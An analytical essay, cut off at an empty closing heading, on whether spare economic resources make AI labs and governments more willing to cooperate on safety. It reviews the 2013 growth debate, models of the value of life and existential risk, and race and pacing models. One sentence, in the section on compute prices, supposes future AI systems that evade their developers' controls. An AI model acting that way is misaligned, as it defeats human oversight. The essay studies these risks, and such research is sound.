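# Does economic slack during the AI transition make safety cooperation more likely?

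## The question and its terms

Economic slack is the resources an actor has left after securing its survival, meeting its obligations and holding its position against rivals. The actor can be a company, a government or a whole society, and the resources can be money, staff, computing power or time. During the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to match and then outdo people at most kinds of work, companies and governments must repeatedly decide how much to give up for safety, such as whether to test a system for another two months or leave out a feature that would sell. Some people who study the transition expect these decisions to go better when resources are plentiful, because comfortable people have more room to be careful and deal fairly with one another. Others expect plenty to make people reckless, and think rivals agree on limits only when they no longer have the resources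 to compete. If comfort helps, a recession during the transition would be bad for safety as well as jobs, and a regulator would have reason to look at an AI company's debts along with its test results.

### Slack, wealth and growth

Macroeconomists use "slack" to mean idle workers and factories, which is nearly the opposite of having money to spare. In a recession, a carmaker may run its plant three days a week. The plant then has plenty of slack in the macroeconomic sense, but the company is short of cash and has a loan payment to make. When orders come back, the idle capacity disappears and the company's reserves begin to refill.

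An actor is in a squeeze when it has already committed nearly all its resources. A boom is a period of fast growth, easy finance and high expectations, which may or may not leave anyone with slack. Arguments about prosperity and safety often confuse four quantities: an actor's wealth, how fast that wealth is growing, its position relative to its rivals, and what it has left after its commitments. An actor can have much of one and little of another, as the example of two imaginary AI companies shows.

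| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Income last year | 57 | 50 |
| Income this year | 60 | 100 |
| Commitments this year | 40 | 98 |
| Left over | 20 | 2 |
| Left over after a safety measure costing 5 | 15 | −3 |

Only Lab A can absorb the safety measure, although Lab B is richer, is growing about twenty times as fast and has the stronger market position. Lab A could lose a third of its income and still pay what it owes, while a 3% drop would leave Lab B unable to pay its bills. Judging the two by revenue or growth would therefore misidentify which one has room for caution.

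The example leaves out borrowing and the cost of keeping up with rivals. In a boom, Lab B could probably borrow the missing 3, so easy finance can substitute for slack as long as lenders stay confident. The 40 that Lab A owes covers only wages and contracts. If Lab A must also spend 18 on chips to stay within reach of Lab B, its real slack is 2, the same as Lab B's. A boom at one company can therefore reduce another's slack even if the second company's own accounts haven't changed.

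### Paying alone and paying together

The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an AI system safely rather than unsafely. In the example it is 5. For real developers it is often a delay, which hurts them more when they are racing. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise get ahead. The basic worry, which Tomasik (2013) describes in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, is that an arms race encourages each side to skimp on safety to improve its odds of winning.

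If Lab A pays the tax alone, it loses the 5 and any gain on its rival that the 5 would have produced. If both labs pay, their ranking stays roughly the same. Safety cooperation means rivals jointly accepting costs or limits for safety, through an agreement, a common rule or mutual restraint. One form is pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

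Cooperation removes the competitive part of the cost but not the cash part. A rule that made both labs spend 5 would still leave Lab B short by 3. But suppose Lab B spends 10 of its 98 on computing power that it needs only to outrun Lab A. An agreement that let both labs drop that spending would leave Lab B with 12, enough to pay the tax with 7 to spare. An agreement can therefore create the slack that pays for it, so finding that cooperative actors have more slack would not by itself prove that the slack came first.

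Slack also affects whether an actor will risk signing an agreement. Tomasik points out that verification was historically the weak point of nuclear arms control, because one side may be arming while the other keeps its word. With 20 in reserve, Lab A could survive being cheated and catch up later. Lab B could not, so it might sensibly refuse a deal even if it wanted the deal to succeed. But slack doesn't guarantee that Lab A will spend more on safety, since it could equally well spend the 20 on more chips.

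### The 2013 debate

The debate over economic growth and AI safety took shape in June 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) whether worlds growing at 1% a year would do better than worlds growing at 4%. FAI stands for "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals remain good for humanity even as it improves itself. The danger is that somebody builds an unfriendly one first. Yudkowsky thought that Friendly AI required serial research, meaning insights that build on one another, so that ten people cannot do ten years of one person's work in a single year. Unfriendly AI seemed to need less serial research, since many teams could work on it in parallel, and it would gain more from raw computing power. Economic growth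 supplies researchers and computers but no extra years, so it should help unfriendly AI more. Yudkowsky said he would rather face a deadline in 2055 than one in 2035. He granted that growth also funds safety research, but noted that it funds the rest of the AI field too. He asked whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to speed up growth, but did not propose slowing the world economy deliberately.

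Wei Dai, replying to Yudkowsky, put illustrative numbers on the idea. Let unfriendly AI take 1,000 units of work and receive 10 a year, and let Friendly AI take 2,000 and receive 1. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, the work done on unfriendly AI after t years is

10 × (e^(0.05t) − 1) / 0.05,

which reaches 1,000 after about 36 years (Dai gave 35). In both cases safety researchers have finished 100 of their 2,000 units by then. Growth in this model therefore does nothing to the amount of safety work that precedes the deadline. It takes away calendar time, and with it the chance that something will happen to change the ten-to-one ratio. If that something has a fixed small chance of happening each year, growth would have to raise the yearly chance almost threefold to make up for the lost years. Dai doubted that it would.

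Most of the replies can be read as claims that growth improves either the ratio or the yearly chance. Paul Christiano, also an AI researcher, first objected that Yudkowsky's case needed five separate claims to hold. He gave none of them better than even odds and put the chance of all five at under 1%. Yudkowsky answered that almost any event looks unlikely if broken into enough steps. Christiano's more interesting objection was that growth accelerates the things people are trying to do, such as educating children and improving governments, but does not accelerate ageing or natural disasters, and accelerates wars and accidents by less than one for one. A faster-growing world should then have fewer wars before reaching any given technological milestone. He also expected people who were fighting a war or staving off social collapse to choose less safe AI. A month earlier, in *The value of prosperity*,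 Christiano (2013) had considered a 1% rise in everyone's real income, weighing the faster pursuit of what people pay for against the harm that comes as a by-product. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, likewise saw no strong case in mid-2013 that slower development would be safer.

Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, made the social version of the argument. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) quotes him as linking prosperity and rising incomes per head to "more liberal postmaterialist values, stable democracy, and peace". Postmaterialist values put self-expression and quality of life ahead of physical and economic security. Shulman also pointed out that AI progress may be only loosely tied to overall economic growth. A slump would speed up AI progress if it led to a war and the war led to an AI arms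 race.

Other commenters on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* discussed trust and money more directly. Eli Tyre wanted advanced AI to arrive in a "high trust, low-scarcity" setting, and suspected that enough stagnation would make society bitter and cutthroat. The commenter owencb treated safety research as a luxury. He argued that a richer society puts a larger share of its people and money into work with no quick return, while AI development is commercially profitable and doesn't need that support. That would shift Dai's ratio. Yudkowsky replied to Christiano with a test that holds wealth constant. He asked whether the world would be better placed if the century of development from 1913 had taken ten fewer years but ended at the same level. He admitted that the debate had made him question his conclusion, but not yet drop it.

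The test is useful because many arguments for growth are really arguments for being rich. The Center on Long-Term Risk also distinguishes wealth from growth. Trade, democracy, stability and time to reflect seem to follow from how much an economy produces. It is much less clear that growing quickly gives a society more wisdom per unit of output. If medieval Europe had raced to the verge of general AI, its institutions would have improved along the way, but it would have missed centuries of learning. But waiting is also dangerous if relations between great powers are getting worse.

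Nobody in the exchange had data that could settle the dispute, and the two camps were mostly describing different effects. Yudkowsky was talking about the speed of AI, while Shulman, Tyre and Christiano's remarks on war were about the attitudes of the society that builds it. Both can be right, because a long economic expansion might bring dangerous AI sooner and also make people readier to handle it sensibly. Neither side quite addressed the question of slack, which is whether, at a given speed of AI development, actors with more to spare are more likely to accept shared limits. Most of the claims about peace and trust are relevant to that question, but Yudkowsky's premise about serial research is not.

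### The channels, and how to tell them apart

Most simply, slack helps safety because a lab with spare money can pay for safety work that it otherwise couldn't. Slack may also work through patience, since an actor that expects to be around in ten years discounts future gains less, and much of the return on safety comes late. It may help actors trust each other, because those with reserves can risk being let down. Fear of loss is a further motive for safety, but it depends more on total wealth than on spare resources. People who already have a great deal gain little from having more and stand to lose everything in a catastrophe. Clancy, in *When technology goes bad*, describes a formal result along these lines, in which a rich enough society may choose to stop growing rather than risk catastrophe.

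It is equally plausible that slack makes cooperation less likely. A long run of good years can breed overconfidence by making disasters seem remote. A boom also increases the rewards of winning, so money that could have paid for testing goes into speed. Hardship, meanwhile, may encourage agreement. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk cites arms control specialist Steven Pifer's suggestion that economic trouble might incline Russia towards disarmament because it would struggle to pay for its weapons. But the same essay acknowledges that a government with a tight budget might cut risk analysis as a luxury. John Maxwell, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, guessed that a moderate growth rate is best, fast enough for peace and long-term thinking but not so fast that technology runs ahead.

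These accounts make different predictions, even where they agree about the overall direction.

| Channel | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability | Safety spending follows money left after commitments, whatever happens to revenue | Labs with large reserves spend no bigger a share on safety than squeezed ones |
| Patience | Secure actors also spend more on other things that pay off late, such as basic research | Secure actors cut long-term projects as readily as others do |
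| Trust | Slack raises the number of agreements between rivals more than it raises lone spending | Comfortable rivals sign as little as desperate ones |
| Fear of loss | Caution rises with total wealth, most of all towards disasters that would take everything | Rich and poor accept the same odds of catastrophe |
| Overconfidence | Estimates of risk fall during booms while the true risk does not | Estimates stay accurate through the boom |
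| Larger prizes | Racing increases with the expected reward, even among actors who judge the risk correctly | Actors race as hard for small rewards as for large ones |
| Crisis as a spur | Agreements cluster after squeezes and mostly save money for both sides | Squeezed rivals drop safety measures and sign nothing |

Timing also helps separate the effect of slack on budgets from its effect on values. A company can spend a windfall on safety within months, but values change much more slowly. Inglehart (2007) argues that prosperity changes what people want from politics mainly by making them feel secure, that income is only a convenient measure of that security, and that people form their priorities when young. If so, the political effects begin ten or fifteen years after prosperity does, when the first cohort to grow up in it starts to vote. If the AI transition takes less time than that,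 a boom during it would come too late to make electorates more tolerant in this way. The security that voters felt decades earlier would matter more, and any quick benefit from new slack would have to come through budgets or through how safe current decision-makers feel.

Comparing rich and poor actors will not settle much, because good management may lead a company both to keep reserves and to take care over safety. Better evidence would come from an unexpected change in one actor's resources that did not affect its rivals or the value of winning, such as a tax refund or a lost lawsuit. Such changes are hard to find in AI because a lab most often gets richer when it has a more capable model, which also makes the race look more worth winning. The lab then has more money to spend on caution and more reason to hurry.

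## Growth theory: does wealth raise what people will pay for safety?

Economists have worked out the fear-of-loss channel in more detail than the others. They argue that each addition to a person's consumption adds less to their well-being than the one before. Someone on a low income spends another thousand dollars on food and rent, while someone on a high income spends it on a slightly better holiday. An extra year of life doesn't lose value in the same way, because a richer person has more to enjoy in that year. As people get richer, they should therefore be willing to give up a larger share of their consumption to avoid a given risk of death.

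### The value of a year of life

Let u(c) be the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from a year at consumption level c, and set the utility of being dead at zero. A year of life is then worth u(c). Dividing by marginal utility u′(c), the utility of one more unit of consumption, converts this into money. Dividing again by c gives the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption:

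v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Suppose someone can escape a 1% chance of dying now by giving up a share s of their consumption in every remaining year. The payment lowers their utility by about s × c × u′(c) a year, and the risk lowers their expected utility by 1% of u(c) a year. They should pay as long as s is below about 1% × v(c).

How v changes with income depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If u(c) = b − 1/c, marginal utility is 1/c², and

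v(c) = (b − 1/c) / (1/c) = bc − 1.

If today's consumption is 1 and v starts at 6, then b equals 7. Doubling consumption raises v to 13, and the share worth giving up rises from about 6% to about 13%. These shares use an approximation for small payments, and the exact values are 5.7% and 11.5%. With logarithmic utility, u(c) = b + ln c, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich the person is. Then v(c) is also b + ln c, and doubling consumption raises v only from 6 to 6.7.

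Economists measure this curvature with a number, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for b − 1/c. A higher γ means that the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption rises.

| Consumption (today = 1) | v if γ = 1 | v if γ = 2 | v if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |

Wealth raises the value of life in every column, but the rise is large only when γ is well above 1. When γ is above 1, utility also has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would make a person only finitely better off.

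### Gambling on AI, and paying to make it safer

The starting value of 6 comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024) by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. Jones begins with the $10 million value that American policymakers typically put on a life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, that is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times average consumption.

Jones then imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Running it for another year adds 10% to consumption and brings an expected loss of 1% × v, so society should stop when v reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated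 risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't switch the AI on at all. Jones made up the 1% and 2% for illustration, so the useful result is the general pattern that people who accept a gamble when they are poorer refuse the same gamble once they are richer.

Wealth should make people much less willing to risk extinction for money, but only slightly less willing to risk it for longer lives, because the value of a longer life doesn't shrink as people get richer. With γ = 2, Jones finds that a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9% is worth taking for 10% growth. If the AI also halves the ordinary death rate by curing diseases, the limit rises to 29%. In Jones's formula, this second limit falls towards 25% as people get richer and v rises, but never goes below it.

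The second paper takes the arrival of AI for granted and asks what its dangers justify spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts with a rough calculation. Avoiding a 1% risk to a $10 million life is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. The full model assumes that

- AI carries a one-off 1% chance of extinction, which arrives after ten years;
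- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- a remaining life is worth 180 times yearly consumption, and future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, mainly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

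Increasing the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million raises the best level of spending from 8.3% to 20.2% of GDP. The effectiveness of the spending matters about as much. If it could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best level would fall from 15.8% to 5.9%. A rich society with few good safety projects could reasonably spend less than a poorer one with many.

### The existential risk Kuznets curve

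Jones treats the danger as given, but growth may itself create new dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, combine the two effects. In their model the level of technology, A, grows by a fixed percentage each year and sets the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a fraction x of that maximum and sacrifices the rest for safety. The yearly hazard of a catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins civilisation is

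hazard = k × A^α × x^β, where k is a constant and β > α > 0.

In the model, better technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption for safety lowers it. The second effect is stronger (β is larger than α), so the hazard would fall if a society froze its consumption and put all further gains into safety.

At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and extra consumption is valuable, so the hazard rises with technology. Eventually extra consumption is worth so little that the planner gives up a growing share of it, and the hazard starts to fall. This rise and fall is called an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution first rises with income and then falls as richer people pay to clean it up. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of surviving indefinitely; otherwise, catastrophe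 is eventually certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with γ = 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics, and growth of 2% a year. They start the curve in 1949 and choose the other numbers so that today's hazard is about 0.1% a year. The hazard then peaks around 25 years from now, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe from today on. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because the world would skip ten years of that hazard.

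According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model made consumption the source of risk, when technology is the more plausible source. The later model ties risk directly to technology and still produces the curve, which seems to me to answer most of his objection.

In these simulations the danger comes from having a technology, but it might instead come from developing one, if each new experiment carries some chance of disaster. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage explaining why the safest rate may still have an upper limit. Stagnation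 prolongs exposure to existing dangers, but running many experiments at once may be more dangerous than running them in turn.

In a simple example of how the two effects balance, a stretch of progress takes 50 years at normal speed. Existing technology poses a risk of 0.1% a year. Experiments add 0.025% a year at normal speed, and that figure rises with the square of the speed.

| Speed | Years needed | Total risk |
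|---|---|---|
| Half | 100 | 10.6% |
| Normal | 50 | 6.3% |
| Double | 25 | 5.0% |
| Four times | 12.5 | 6.3% |

Double speed is safest here, but half speed would be safest if experiments added 0.4% risk a year at normal speed. Someone who thinks building new AI systems is far more dangerous than living with the current ones can therefore accept the model and still want to slow down. In the model, all technology also speeds up together, whereas Yudkowsky worried that growth helps unsafe AI more than safe AI.

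### Dividing a bigger pie

The falling value of extra consumption also supports a hopeful argument about rivalry. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, uses the word "Paretotopian" for futures in which almost everyone is far better off. If resources are about to grow enormously, even a modest share will be more than anyone has now. Rivals should then care less about the size of their share than about reaching that future safely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a related political point in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get rich so quickly that it could seriously consider policies it couldn't before.

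The strength of this argument depends on γ. Suppose two rivals each hold half of the world's resources, and one can make a reckless move that would raise its share to 90% but might destroy everyone. With γ = 2 and today's half-share counted as c = 1, success would raise that rival's utility from 6 to 6.44, so it would accept up to a 6.9% chance of destruction. If the world's resources first grow a hundredfold, success would raise its utility only from 6.990 to 6.994, and the acceptable chance drops to 0.06%. By this measure, abundance makes compromise about a hundred times more attractive. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the acceptable chance falls only from 8.9% to 5.3%.

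Growth does much less for goods whose value depends on rank (positional goods). Only one country can have the strongest army, for example. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country in AI is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If both countries became ten times richer, they still could not both lead. A rival that cared only about its share would accept a 44% chance of destruction to raise that share from 50% to 90%, however large the total.

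Most governments and companies care about both wealth and rank. Suppose each rival in the example with γ = 2 gets a utility bonus equal to its share, so that holding half adds 0.5. The acceptable chance of destruction now falls from 11.5% to about 5% when resources grow a hundredfold, and further growth never takes it below 5%. Rank accounts for about half of the gain from the reckless move today and 99% in the richer world, so abundance can end conflict over material things and still leave rivals fighting over rank.

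Market leadership is probably easier to compromise on than military leadership. Shareholders want it mainly for the profits, and several companies can profit from a growing market. But a larger GDP would not make a government that fears conquest safe. Even rivals who care only about their rank can agree to limits that leave it unchanged, such as an equal delay for both. Such a deal will appeal more to the leader than to a challenger who expects to take the lead, and slack helps if the leader can afford to compensate the challenger for waiting.

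### Who acts on the willingness to pay

Jones's models and those of Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe what a single planner should do for everyone. A commenter on *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 model, objected that this leaves out nearly all of the problem. A planner for the whole world would have no reason to build nuclear weapons, and would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop Covid-19. Real governments spend money on dangerous weapons because they fear falling behind, and they can do so at any level of consumption.

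Another commenter replied that neglect of future generations causes more underspending than poor coordination among the living. Jones's second paper gives some reason to doubt this, because it justifies very large spending without counting future generations. The first commenter also pointed out that caring about the distant future can make rivals fight harder to control it. Patience, a supposed benefit of slack, could therefore make a race worse.

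Actual spending seems far below what the theory recommends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They consider the estimate much too low because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work aimed partly at smaller disasters. But even if Ord missed 99% of the relevant spending, the true total would be only $10 billion, compared with nearly $300 billion for 1% of American GDP.

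Greater wealth can make up for some failures of cooperation. Suppose a country has a quarter of the world's consumption, and a programme costing 10% of that country's consumption would remove a 1% risk of extinction for everyone. If all countries shared the bill, each would pay 2.5% of its consumption, which is well worth it when v is 6. The country would not pay the full 10% alone. But if its consumption doubled and γ were 2, it would be willing to pay 11.5%, so it could fund the programme alone.

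An AI company is in a much weaker position to do this. Its owners bear the cost of a delay but receive only a tiny part of the benefit, so making them richer is unlikely to be enough. Competition can even reverse the effect of extra money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which more resources per company always bring advanced AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market. Jones suggests that governments might tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research.

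Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their results depend on policy. In one example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of the level of technology, A, so the hazard after t years is A / (1 + t)². Civilisation can survive if A grows more slowly than 1 + t, but catastrophe becomes certain if an acceleration makes A grow faster. They respond that governments don't have to act well today, as long as they eventually do. When the danger comes from existing technologies, they argue, slowing down reduces total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. They don't estimate how likely such a failure is, and call for more research on it.

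The spread of farming gives some reason to worry. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farming replaced hunting and gathering even though early farmers were less healthy and worse fed, because farmland supported more people and the larger groups won the fights over territory. Production rose, but nobody was in a position to choose whether the change was worth it. Assadi also thinks people today have unusual freedom to pursue things other than survival, because incomes are far above subsistence. But slack gives them that freedom only while competition doesn't force them to use it up.

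### Good decades and good years

Even if governments acted on people's willingness to pay, a short boom would barely change it. With γ = 2, a boom that added 6% to consumption would raise the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a 1% risk of death from about 6% to 6.4%. A recession that cut consumption by 5% would lower it to 5.7%. Large increases come from doublings of consumption, which take 35 years at 2% growth. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why the graphs for the 2020 model span centuries when people usually expect AI to bring either extinction or safety within 20 to 100 years. The commenter also noted that faster growth seemed to raise the risk over the first hundred years.

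A temporary boom might raise risk. In the 2024 simulation, the world has not yet reached the turning point, so the planner is still spending nothing on safety. If technology were 10% more advanced for a few years and then returned to its old path, the yearly hazard would be 10% higher while the boost lasted. After the turning point, the same boost would lower the hazard by about 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that zero spending before the turning point is unrealistic and show that small changes to the model remove it, so the 10% increase is probably too pessimistic. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* finds that in the 2020 model, too, a boom followed by a bust raises total risk, while a bust followed by a boom lowers it.

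In the 2024 model, a planner who learns that growth will speed up has more to lose from a catastrophe, and so may tighten safety policy before anyone is richer. But an AI company that expects most of the gains to go to the winner of the race could respond to the same news by hurrying.

The dangerous period may also be too short for national wealth to change much. Gan models a development period that lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under one of the safer plans, developers pause for safety research, then resume development while using spare computing power for more safety work. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. The numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, but the loss is small by the standards of growth theory. With v at 6 and γ at 2, people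 should already be willing to give up 15% of all their consumption to avoid a 3% risk of death. If a country as rich as the United States turned down Gan's plan, a lack of wealth would probably not be the reason.

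## Race models: when spare resources buy safety and when they buy speed

A planner who gets richer spends more on safety, but an AI developer with a rival can spend the extra money on getting ahead. Economists study this choice with race models, in which each developer decides how much to spend on safety, or how fast to go, knowing that its rivals face the same decision. They look for an equilibrium, where no developer would gain by changing only its own choice.

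The main race models don't include developers' bank balances, but they do include things that tend to change along with slack, such as the price of computing power, the discount rate and the size of the prize for winning. Their results therefore bear only indirectly on whether slack makes developers more careful.

### Cheaper computing power for everyone

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens to safety when computing power ("compute") gets cheaper. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If it puts X_p into performance and X_s into safety, it gets

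performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

A and B are the developer's productivity at each task. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and a value of 0.5 means quadrupling the compute doubles the result. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as the system gets more capable. s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding one.

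The developers then compete for a prize worth 1. Each one's chance of winning, q, is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers. In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses, and a disaster costs every developer d. If σ is the chance that nobody causes one and r is the price of a unit of compute, a developer's expected payoff is

σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_s + X_p).

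Jensen and colleagues could not solve this with algebra, so they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values and looked for patterns. With identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if it is above. This is because multiplying both kinds of compute by c > 1 multiplies the odds of safety by c^(α − θβ), which is above 1 only if θ is below α/β.

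Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1, and two developers each start with odds of 9 to 1.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's odds after doubling both kinds of compute | 10.7 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 |
| Chance that neither causes a disaster, before | 81% | 81% |
| Chance that neither causes a disaster, after | 84% | 75% |
| Extra safety compute needed to keep the old odds if performance compute doubles | 41% | 300% |

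Even when θ is 2, more compute need not make anyone less safe. A developer that began with 10 units on safety and 90 on performance could double its total to 200, put 34 into safety and 166 into performance, and keep its odds at 9 to 1. But the extra safety would lower its chance of winning, while its rival would share the benefit. The payoffs push developers to move compute towards safety as their odds get worse, so the equilibrium shifts in the same direction as the table suggests, but by less.

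Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues suggest it is low for self-driving cars, since few people would buy a fast car that crashes. They also cite 2022 research in which chatbots trained to be helpful and chatbots trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. That is mildly encouraging about rude or dangerous answers, but it is little evidence about systems that could evade their developers' controls, for which θ could easily be higher.

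Unlike cheaper compute, a gift of cash would not change what developers do in this model, because they already buy all the compute they find worthwhile. Cash would matter to a developer that couldn't borrow enough to buy the compute it wanted. For that developer, extra cash would work like a cut in the price of compute, and could raise or lower safety depending on θ.

### A subsidy for one developer

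If only one developer gets cheaper compute, the effect depends on the size of the subsidy. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, for much the same reason as a general price cut. The developer that gets it buys more performance, and its rival may put less into safety to keep up. A very large subsidy makes a disaster less likely. Once the rival has almost no chance of winning, the subsidised developer gains little from more performance and can use its cheap compute for safety. In the model, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100% as that developer's price approaches zero.

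A moderate amount of slack may therefore be worse than none, and slack helps most when it comes with an overwhelming lead. That conclusion depends partly on the model's assumption that the size of the prize is fixed. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it would not strictly hold if developers valued more capable AI for its own sake, or wanted it sooner even without a rival. Both seem likely, since a company with no competitors can still sell more of a better product, and its investors would still prefer to be repaid sooner.

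In the model, whether it is better to subsidise the more careful developer depends partly on why it is careful. If it believes that safety is hard to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising it raises safety when its rival thinks that safety is trivially easy. The same subsidy can lower safety when their beliefs differ only a little. If the developer is careful because it expects a disaster to be more harmful, it is often better to subsidise its less careful rival. The rival can then race a little less hard, while the careful developer would have sacrificed little safety even without a subsidy.

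### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the speed of development rather than how developers divide their compute. It followed public calls for pacing from the heads of AI companies. In the model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than full speed, and neither company can speed it up. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what current safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk can rise as the more advanced company moves further beyond that point.

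Pacing here means that both companies advance exactly as fast as safety does. Let a unit of progress raise a company's own profit at rate m and lower its rival's at rate n, where m is larger than n. If the hazard is constant whenever the companies are ahead of safety, then

- below (1 − g) × (m − n), permanent pacing is not an equilibrium;
- between (1 − g) × (m − n) and (1 − g) × m, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
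- above (1 − g) × m, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Suppose full speed is one unit a year, safety advances by half a unit a year, m is 30% and n is 20%. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 5% if both pace. Because racing adds only 5 points of growth, both companies prefer that both pace if the hazard is above 5% a year. But a company whose rival will race regardless loses 15 points of growth by slowing down, half of its own 30%, so it should slow down only if the hazard is above 15% a year.

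Between 5% and 15%, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead races even though it would lose only 1.5% of its value by slowing down while its rival kept racing. If it expected the rival to start pacing after catching up, it would slow down, and both would end up better off.

Faster safety research would help by lowering both cutoffs. If safety advanced by 0.8 units a year instead of 0.5, the first would fall from 5% to 2% and the second from 15% to 6%. Companies with slack might be able to speed up the research by funding it, though in the model they don't control the rate of safety progress.

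A lower discount rate also favours pacing, as long as the hazard rises during a race. The gains from racing come early, while much of the danger comes later, when safety has fallen far behind. A patient company gives those later years more weight. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by 1.5 percentage points for every year of racing, with the other numbers as before, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the following values, in years of current profit.

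| Discount rate | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10.00 | 7.60 | Yes |
| 25% | 5.00 | 4.78 | Yes |
| 40% | 2.86 | 2.94 | No |

If the hazard were constant, it would reduce early and late profits alike, and the discount rate would not affect whether pacing is better than racing.

A company short of cash probably behaves like one with a high discount rate. This is an inference, because the companies in the model have no finances and cannot go bankrupt. A company that discounts future profits at 15% a year and has about a 25% yearly chance of running out of money should value those profits as if its discount rate were about 40%, because it may not survive to collect them. In the table, pacing is impossible at that rate.

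But development costs nothing in the model, so a pause saves no money. Real training runs are expensive, and an agreement to run fewer of them could keep a struggling company in business, as it would have for the hypothetical Lab B. Financial pressure makes a company less patient but also more eager to cut costs. Impatience is probably the stronger effect for a company that needs an impressive new model to raise its next round of funding, and cost-cutting for one whose investors would accept a slower schedule.

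Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that develop systems internally and release them after a fixed lag. A company can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the company has a lasting lead. If the hazard is high enough, pacing survives any lag, because even a secret lead isn't worth the danger. At intermediate hazards, pacing can survive only if the lag is short enough.

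More patient companies can tolerate a longer lag, even when the hazard is constant. In the numerical example, with a hazard of 6% a year, pacing survives a lag of up to about 12 months if companies discount at 15%. The limit is six months at 25% and under four months at 40%. A company in financial trouble would therefore need a much more up-to-date view of its rival's work before it could trust an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that one way to shorten the lag is to place outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, inside the companies.

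### What cartels do in good times and bad

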